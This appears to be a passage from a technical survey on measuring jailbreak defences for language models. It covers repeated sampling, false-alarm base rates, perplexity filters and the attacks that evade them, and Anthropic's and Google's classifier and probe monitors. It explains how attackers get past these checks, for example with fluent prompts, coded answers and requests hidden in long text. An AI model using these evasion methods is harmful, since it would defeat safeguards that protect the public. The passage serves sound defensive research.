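With $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. The figure of 392 attempts comes from a paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, a suffix search method from 2023, but its own method had 392 answers per request to choose from and GCG had only one.

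They also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts, though with a different judge. Any new attack should therefore have to beat the baseline of repeating the plain request.

That experiment used an unusually high temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models, and sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain requests 100 times. The model had refused all 50 when asked once. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by phrase matching and 50% by their rubric judge. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated the rate at roughly 42%.

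Many researchers set the model to always choose the most probable token, which gives the same answer every time. Beyer and colleagues object that real chatbots don't work this way, so a model that looks safe in the test may still produce harmful answers in use. Temperature can also change how often repeated attempts succeed, even when the average success rate of a single attempt stays the same. Suppose one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, for an average of 20%. After 20 attempts at each, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded with the first request but not the second. If both requests succeed 20% of the time, the average is unchanged, but each has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of shift at higher temperatures, as many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

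The requests used to test models differ too, and some are not clearly harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps, and even the safest model tested "failed" on 31% of the set without any attack. Test sets are also often small. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a defence that appears to lower the rate from 55% to 45% may have had no effect.

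Minor technical choices also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one Llama model with several reasonable versions of the chat format, token filter and numerical precision, and success ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt reduced the rate to 47%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found that even the best single setting of an attack fails on some requests that succeed under other settings. A developer who fixes only the cases counted in the headline figure may leave the model vulnerable to those requests.

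Nasr and colleagues say their results are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they kept the tests from each defence's original paper. A fair comparison would use the same requests, judge, sampling settings and number of attempts for every defence. Plotting attack success against the number of attempts also helps, since two defences that look equal after one attempt may differ greatly after a hundred.

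### False alarms and the base rate

The first measure of how a defence affects ordinary users is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags or blocks. Nearly all requests are harmless, so even a rate that sounds low can affect an unacceptable number of them.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a filter catches every malicious one. If the filter also flags 6.29% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, it raises 62,837 false alarms, and only 1.6% of its roughly 63,800 flags are correct. The table repeats the calculation for two lower false-positive rates.

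| Harmless prompts flagged | False alarms | All flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.29% | 62,837 | 63,837 | 1.6% |
| 0.38% | 3,796 | 4,796 | 21% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1,500 | 67% |

The lower rates are realistic. Anthropic's guard classifiers are separate models that block harmful prompts or answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version refused 0.38% of real traffic and that their newer system flags 0.05%. Both figures include any flags that were correct.

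At one minute per flag, a person would need 1,064 hours to review the flags at the highest false-positive rate in the table and 25 hours at the lowest. If attacks were rarer, with 100 malicious prompts per million instead of 1,000, only 17% of the flags would be correct even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

A rate this low is hard to verify on a small test set. One of the larger public sets for this purpose has 1,306 harmless prompts. If a filter flags none of them, its true rate could still be as high as 0.23% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless prompts with none flagged. These tests take little compute because each prompt needs only one answer and no search for an attack.

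### Other costs to record

A low average false-positive rate can hide a high rate for a small group of users. If one prompt in a thousand is a legitimate biology question and all the false alarms are on those questions, an overall rate of 0.05% means the filter blocks half of them. A defence against biological weapons is likely to make most of its mistakes on questions from students and researchers in nearby fields, so its developers should measure refusals on legitimate scientific questions separately.

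Evaluations should also include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about stabbing a balloon to make it pop. Beyer and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, papers on defences don't properly account for the trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests. Many report scores on general ability tests but no results on these dangerous-sounding prompts. The attack success rate and the false-positive rate have to come from the same version of the defence at the same threshold, because a stricter threshold lowers attack success but raises false positives.

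A defence may also lower the quality of the answers it lets through, especially if it rewrites prompts or retrains the model. Comparisons like AlpacaEval measure this. Delay matters too, both before the first word appears and until the answer is complete, and the slowest few percent of requests can annoy users even if the average delay is acceptable. Defences can also add computation to every request, harmless or not. Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23%, and this and their refusal rate made them less practical to deploy.

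## Filtering prompts by how improbable their text is

Jain and colleagues chose a perplexity filter as their baseline for detection. It flags prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability, and it needs no training or examples of attacks.

### Computing perplexity

For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use the standard definition:

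$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given all the tokens before it, whereas the bigram measure described earlier uses only the previous token. Dividing by $t$ turns the sum into an average, so a text doesn't score high merely because it is long.

The table works this out for two four-token texts, with made-up probabilities.

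| Text | Probability of each token | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train was late | 0.02, 0.1, 0.25, 0.2 | $10^{-4}$ | 10 |
| late purple the seven | 0.002, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.001 | $10^{-12}$ | 1,000 |

For a text of four tokens, the perplexity is one divided by the fourth root of the product of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

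Perplexity depends on a text's wording and spelling, and indicates little about its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports values from GPT-2, a small older model. "This film is good" scores 137 and "This film is bad" scores 237, but "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. One typing error can therefore make a short prompt look as suspicious as an attack.

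### Whole-prompt and windowed filters

The simplest filter computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and flags it if it exceeds a threshold. An attacker can get around this by adding ordinary text. If a 25-token suffix has a perplexity of 1,000 and the other 25 tokens have a perplexity of 10, the whole prompt scores 100. With 500 other tokens at the same perplexity of 10, it scores only about 12. Some attacks do place the suffix inside a long prepared template. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes one with a template of about 500 tokens and a suffix of about 25.

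A windowed filter cuts the prompt into short chunks and flags the whole prompt if any chunk scores above the threshold. A ten-token window inside the suffix would still score 1,000, however much text surrounds it. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* evaluates each token, taking its neighbours into account.

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter, with windows of ten tokens. Each model computed the perplexity of the prompts it was about to answer. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in AdvBench, or of any window in those requests for the windowed filter. Neither filter therefore flags a plain harmful request, which the model must be trained to refuse. They didn't choose the threshold to give a particular false-positive rate, so that rate depends on how the perplexity of ordinary prompts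 compares with the highest in AdvBench.

The windowed filter caught every optimised suffix on all five models. The whole-prompt filter did too, except on ChatGLM, where 1% got through. The table shows how many harmless AlpacaEval instructions the same filters flagged.

| Model | Flagged by whole-prompt filter (%) | Flagged by windowed filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Guanaco | 5.7 | 16.2 |
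| MPT-Chat | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| ChatGLM | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Average | 6.3 | 8.9 |

The rates differ between models by a factor of four for the whole-prompt filter and more than six for the windowed one, so a developer can't assume that one model's rate holds for another. Jain and colleagues called the filter "heavy-handed" and said that dropping one in ten harmless queries would be untenable. If attacks are rare, nearly all flags at that rate are false alarms, as the base-rate calculation above showed.

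### Attackers who optimise for low perplexity

Those suffixes came from a search that took no account of the filter. Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of it and added perplexity to the loss that the search tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first term is low when the model starts to agree to the request, and the second is low when the suffix is probable text. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. At $\alpha = 0.1$, almost every attack passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. With larger weights, the attack's success rate fell below that of the harmful requests with no suffix.

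Shorter suffixes helped the attacker. The table gives results for $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten-token windows. The last column roughly estimates the combined success rate by multiplying the other two, assuming they are independent.

| Suffix length | Jailbreak succeeds (%) | Passes windowed filter (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32 | 17 | 5 |
| 10 tokens | 52 | 32 | 17 |
| 5 tokens | 34 | 27 | 9 |

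A long suffix has more places where an improbable token can trigger the filter, while a very short one probably gives the search too few tokens to change. Even at the best length for the attacker, the estimated success rate is far below what the ordinary attack reached without a filter, which was 79% on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco.

Jain and colleagues attributed this to the search method and did not conclude that the filter was strong. The text search could change only a few tokens and could not satisfy both terms, whereas they would expect an attacker adjusting thousands of pixels in an image to do so quickly. They warned that text optimisers might improve rapidly.

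The attacks did improve. Boreiko and colleagues criticised the test for using models with little safety training and an attack that did poorly even on Vicuna, which they said created a false sense of security. Their own adapted attacks, described above, discarded candidates whose perplexity exceeded the limit instead of adding perplexity to the loss. PRS kept its 62% success rate against Llama 2 even with the windowed filter from the Maryland study.

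The adapted suffixes did not have to be fluent to pass the bigram filter. Their median perplexity under the bigram model fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the limit of 38,276, but their median perplexity under Llama 2 itself was still 56,338. A filter that passes 99.9% of ordinary text has to let through some very odd passages, and attackers can exploit this. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the limit so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2.

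Filtering out improbable text may not stop jailbreaks even when the filter rejects more harmless prompts than most developers would accept. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) set a threshold that rejects 5% of real user prompts. On Llama 2, GCG still succeeded 14% of the time, and a newer search method succeeded 38% of the time.

### Combining perplexity with prompt length

Alon and Kamfonas tried to reduce the false alarms. They generated 1,407 attack prompts by running the suffix search on Vicuna for 50 hours, and collected about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources. They then used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of every prompt. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or other languages.

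Attack prompts are long because the suffix follows a complete request, while many of the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity are very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier, built from decision trees, on perplexity and the number of tokens. It caught 355 of the 359 automated attacks in the test set. Its F2 score on these attacks, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, was 99.1%, against 91.6% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000 alone. A score that high with four missed attacks implies almost no false alarms.

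That is a large improvement on the rates in the Maryland study, though the harmless test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and real users may write differently. Alon and Kamfonas also didn't test an attacker who knew about the classifier. Such an attacker could change the prompt's length as well as its perplexity.

The test set also held 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand for GPT-4. The classifier missed all of them.

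### Attacks in fluent text

Handwritten jailbreaks are usually ordinary prose. Some automated attacks, such as PAIR, are also fluent because they use a language model to write the prompt and revise it after each answer. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, compared it with GCG on four models, with and without a perplexity filter. The table gives success rates in percent.

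| Target model | GCG, no filter | GCG, filter | PAIR, no filter | PAIR, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 56 | 3 | 88 | 81 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57 | 1 | 51 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 0 | 48 | 40 |

The filter stopped nearly all the gibberish but did little against PAIR on three of the models. On GPT-3.5, it blocked two thirds of PAIR's successes. PAIR was also much cheaper than GCG. It found a jailbreak in 34 seconds on average, for about three cents, while GCG needed nearly two hours on a graphics processor. A filter that drives attackers from GCG to PAIR therefore doesn't make them spend more.

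Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *JailbreakBench*, a shared set of attacks and defences. With the filter on, GCG succeeded against Vicuna 3% of the time, PAIR 69% and a handwritten jailbreak 90%. They point out that attacks prepared against an undefended model give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

More recently, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested perplexity filtering in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and sent them to six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using five filter thresholds. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting tests, 346 of which produced a successful jailbreak. This is less surprising given that they define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with ordinary perplexity, but the prompts were already public and nobody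 had tuned them to get past a filter.

Attackers can also keep the improbable text very short. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, added phrases of two or four words to texts so that a judge model would overrate them, then tried to detect the phrases by perplexity. The best F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. Flagging every text would have scored 0.67, because half the texts in the test contained an attack.

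The results are similar for prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text.

Fluent attacks still sometimes work on much newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an automated search through many rewordings succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Claude Fable 5. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording, with no search or feedback, succeeded in 7.6% of attempts. These rates are per attempt, so the share of requests that an attacker eventually gets answered may be higher.

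Jailbreak prompts can be written in fluent language, but the filter was based on the assumption that they read like nonsense, which was true of the prompts one search method produced in 2023.

### Detecting adversarial images

Image researchers had made a similar mistake with detectors, many of which relied on statistical oddities in the adversarial examples of the day. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They considered attackers who don't know about the detector, attackers who know everything about it, and attackers who know how it works but don't have the trained detector.

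Six of the ten defences did much worse than their inventors believed, even against attacks not designed to evade them. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, five gave no extra protection, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple images. One defence retrained a digit classifier with an additional category for adversarial examples, and it detected 98.5% of attacks not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained classifier directly and succeeded every time, while the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. For attackers without access to the trained detector, they built a substitute, attacked that, and used the resulting examples against the original.

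They also found that the choice of loss function was critical, because the most obvious one often made a defence look much stronger than it was. This is directly relevant to the Maryland result, where the obvious loss function for attacking a perplexity filter, a weighted sum of the two goals, failed, but discarding candidates over the filter's limit worked.

### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a theoretical reason to doubt such detectors. The paper defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for each input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Tramèr proved that one can use such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance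 $\epsilon/2$, with no more errors.

The classifier works as follows. Given an altered picture $\hat{x}$, it runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label instead. Suppose the attacker moved the picture by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search must then find something, because the original $x$ is within reach and the detector accepts it. Whatever input $x'$ it finds can't be far from the original:

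$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ and accepted $x'$, so its label for $x'$ is correct.

Searching every nearby picture would take too much computation for a practical classifier, but Tramèr used the theorem to check claims about detectors. One detector for small colour pictures had a claimed accuracy of 75% under attacks of size 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined implied a similar breakthrough, which none of the inventors had claimed. The implied classifiers would be unremarkable if unlimited computation made robust classification easy. Tramèr argues that it probably doesn't, because the shortage seems to be of data and nobody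 knows how to turn extra computation into robustness.

The theorem can apply to text as long as the attacker stays within a fixed distance and the distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If a program sorts film reviews into good and bad, and an attacker may change at most four words, a robust detector would imply a classifier that withstands two changed words.

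Jailbreaks don't fit these conditions well. The attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, so no fixed distance limits the changes. Tramèr also leaves open the case of adversarial patches, visible stickers that cover one part of a picture, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A suffix measured by its length is a similar case. More importantly, the hard part of the classifier's job is to recover the right label despite the attacker's changes. A chatbot doesn't need to do this for a harmful request, because refusing is already the right answer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a good jailbreak detector is infeasible, and the reason to distrust perplexity filters is their test results.

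### Uses that remain

A perplexity filter still takes little compute. The Gemini paper notes that a model already computes the necessary probabilities when it processes a prompt, so a well-built filter may add no computation. Boreiko and colleagues think providers could gain considerable safety from one with little downside for users, and mention that NVIDIA recommends such a check for production systems.

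Jain and colleagues suggest sending suspicious prompts to other defences instead of discarding them, or using the flags to help identify malicious users. Sending prompts to another defence makes false alarms much less harmful. If the filter flags 6.3% of prompts and the next check takes as much computation as writing an answer, total computation rises by about 6%, and a harmless user whose prompt is flagged may notice only a short delay.

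Developers should set the threshold using their system's own harmless traffic, at a false-positive rate they choose. They should measure that rate separately for code, web addresses and mathematics, which the Gemini paper lists as likely false alarms, and for each language. The bigram filter of Boreiko and colleagues rejected most of the Finnish translations but none of the Chinese or Korean ones.

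*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a related filter for requests that an attacker has hidden in a code or cipher. Tokenisers give common strings their own tokens, so encoded text breaks into shorter tokens than plain text. The filter only has to count the characters per token, which doesn't require a language model.

Prompts with low perplexity still need other checks. Fluent jailbreaks score low, so any classifier meant to stop them has to examine every prompt, including those that pass the perplexity filter.

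## Using trained classifiers on prompts, answers and activations

To catch a fluent jailbreak, a filter has to classify text by its meaning, and it can examine the model's answer as well as the prompt. A jailbreak can take almost any form, but the attacker gains nothing until the model writes the forbidden content, such as instructions for making a weapon. That content is harmful whatever prompt produced it, and a filter can check for it before the user sees it. By contrast, an image classifier outputs only a label such as "ostrich", which looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so checking it requires classifying the image again.

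Anthropic has published the most detailed account of guard classifiers that work this way. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to block universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They chose universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong.

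### From written rules to two classifiers

The developers first write a constitution, a list of rules in plain language that sorts topics into harmful and harmless. For chemical weapons, the harmful topics include buying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while common medicines and high-school chemistry are among the harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues found the harmless list essential for limiting refusals of legitimate questions.

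A language model without safety training then writes questions on all these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes any refusals. Programs then augment the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and contractors supply ordinary harmless prompts. If the rules change, the developers can generate new data and retrain without collecting real examples.

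They use the data to train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier checks the prompt, and also blocks prompts in which the user tries to agree on a code with the model, since a coded answer might get past the output classifier. The output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it. Chatbots display answers as the model writes them, so a classifier that waited for the end would either delay the whole answer or act after the user had read it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

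Each training example has only one label, for the whole answer, but the classifier has to make a prediction at every token. If $z_t$ is its raw score after token $t$, and $\sigma$ converts scores to probabilities between 0 and 1, the prediction during training is

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

The loss compares $p_t$ with the label at every token. The first term lets every token contribute to learning, which keeps training stable. The second uses the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier works in practice, because the system can't undo a decision to stop. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

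A classifier may recognise a harmful answer too late. To test this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts and cut each flagged answer at the token where the output classifier would have stopped it. A judge model rated 117 of the shortened answers harmful, or 1.17% of the original 10,000.

### How people and programs tested the first system

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype in a bug bounty run through the company HackerOne. It chose 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of them actively took part. They knew the system's design, were given ten questions about such weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues describe the total effort as over 3,000 hours, based on an estimate of 4,720 hours with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

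None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, the rubric threshold described earlier. One report appeared to, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer. Defenders therefore have to test the software around a classifier as thoroughly as the classifier itself.

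Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on systems with different safeguards. The success rate was about 16% on a model without safety training, 14% on the ordinary safety-trained model, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 16% figure is low, probably because many participants had changed the question's meaning to get it past the classifiers.

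The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. Sharma and colleagues then built a second system with smaller classifiers, a longer harmless list and new thresholds. They tested it only with automated evaluations. The 3,000 hours of red teaming were spent on the prototype, so they don't show that the second system is robust. On 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the second system reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement. It was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

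A public demonstration that month was a better test of a classifier system in use. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that participants had an easier task than real attackers would, because a grading program told them whether an answer was detailed enough and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

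### Judging an answer together with its prompt

In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited weaknesses in this design. One spread the harmful request through a long and otherwise harmless text, where the input classifier missed it. The other got the model to disguise its answer, which sometimes could be understood only alongside the prompt, and the output classifier did not have access to the prompt.

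Their new system, Constitutional Classifiers++, began with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier already worked well for this. But it took about 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read the answers.

They compared systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions at the same half-detail threshold. Participants found 13 in 695,000 queries against the earlier pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the 2 against the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, but took 100 hours to find.

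### Adding a cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage therefore leads only to a second check.

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

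$$\frac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

units. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so any further saving had to come mainly from there. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade took less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computation.

This system was about as hard to break as the exchange classifier, with 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. No participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in a bounty can therefore miss a universal jailbreak that exists, which is a reason for caution about the final system's results too.

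### Reading the model's activations with a probe

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, the probe's score is

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

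where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The protected model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, some 20,000 times as many.

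Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The first is smoothing. A single odd token can produce a high score, so the probe averages its scores over the last $M$ tokens, with $M=16$ in their experiments:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The second is to weight the loss towards the tokens where the smoothed score is highest. For an exchange of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss is

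$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t \,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is small when the predicted probability is close to the label. The setting $\tau$, which was set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores.

If the smoothed scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −3 and 3, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%. If the exchange is harmful, the probe receives almost no penalty for treating its innocent opening as harmless. With equal weights, the probe would have to raise its score on openings that harmful and harmless exchanges share. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all of the penalty comes from the false alarm at the third point, which could have cut off the answer in actual use.

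Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, written by people whose attacks they had not used in training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the large one, but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Leaving out the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers made it worse.

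Combining the probe with the large classifier worked much better than using either alone. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of the two ordinary classifiers, so one was more likely to catch an attack that the other missed. However, the attacks were static, and none was designed to fool a probe.

### The final system

The final version runs a linear probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

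$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe gives an exchange 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is $1.1 - 1.35 = -0.25$. If the probe gives a second exchange 2 and the classifier gives it 1, the final score is $1.1 + 0.45 = 1.55$. With a hypothetical refusal threshold of 0, the system would allow the first exchange and block the second, although the probe gave both the same score.

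For a month from December 1, 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received. The other 94.5% of traffic never reached the classifier, so an attacker who can keep the probe's score below the first threshold doesn't have to evade the classifier.

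The table compares the four systems. Computation is relative to the earlier pair of classifiers.

| System | Computation (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
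| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The saving in computation is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

The improvement for ordinary users is smaller than the usual comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but its reimplementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

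The evidence on robustness is even weaker. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. If vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate, one vulnerability in 198,000 queries gives a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of 0.028 per thousand, well above the rate measured for the oldest system. Anthropic also changed the conditions between tests by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000, and using the classifiers to guard different models.

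Anthropic also ran these tests on its own product. Everyone who wrote the paper works there, and the company set the questions, recruited the participants with HackerOne's help and designed the grading. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but they don't name the experts who broke the two-stage cascade.

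### Probes at Google and the question of adaptive attacks

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Averaging over a long prompt can make a short harmful passage hard to detect. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so they designed probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text.

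Their cascade uses two thresholds to allow prompts with a low probe score, block those with a high score, and send the rest to a language model. One such cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, with about a fiftieth of the computation. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check. Letting the probe block prompts on its own saves computation, but leaves its most confident mistakes uncorrected.

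*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that scores every token of a request and of the work an AI agent then does.

The two companies differ on how well probes resist attackers who adapt. Anthropic argues that a prompt can trick a model's final output more easily than its internal activations. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They examined probes on prompts alone, for a different kind of harm, so their result doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about the combined system. But Anthropic used only old attacks when it tested its probe by itself, and researchers broke several small open detectors in 2025 by adapting their attacks to them. A cautious conclusion is that probes greatly reduce the compute needed for monitoring and catch some attacks that other classifiers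 miss, but their resistance to a determined attacker is unproven.

### Deciding how much harmless content to block

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier's boundary tends to reach only low-risk content. The company made the margin larger than ever before for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 and considered unusually capable in cybersecurity and biology.

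Before the launch, a public bug bounty on Fable 5's safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media reported that the bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on particular simple tasks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

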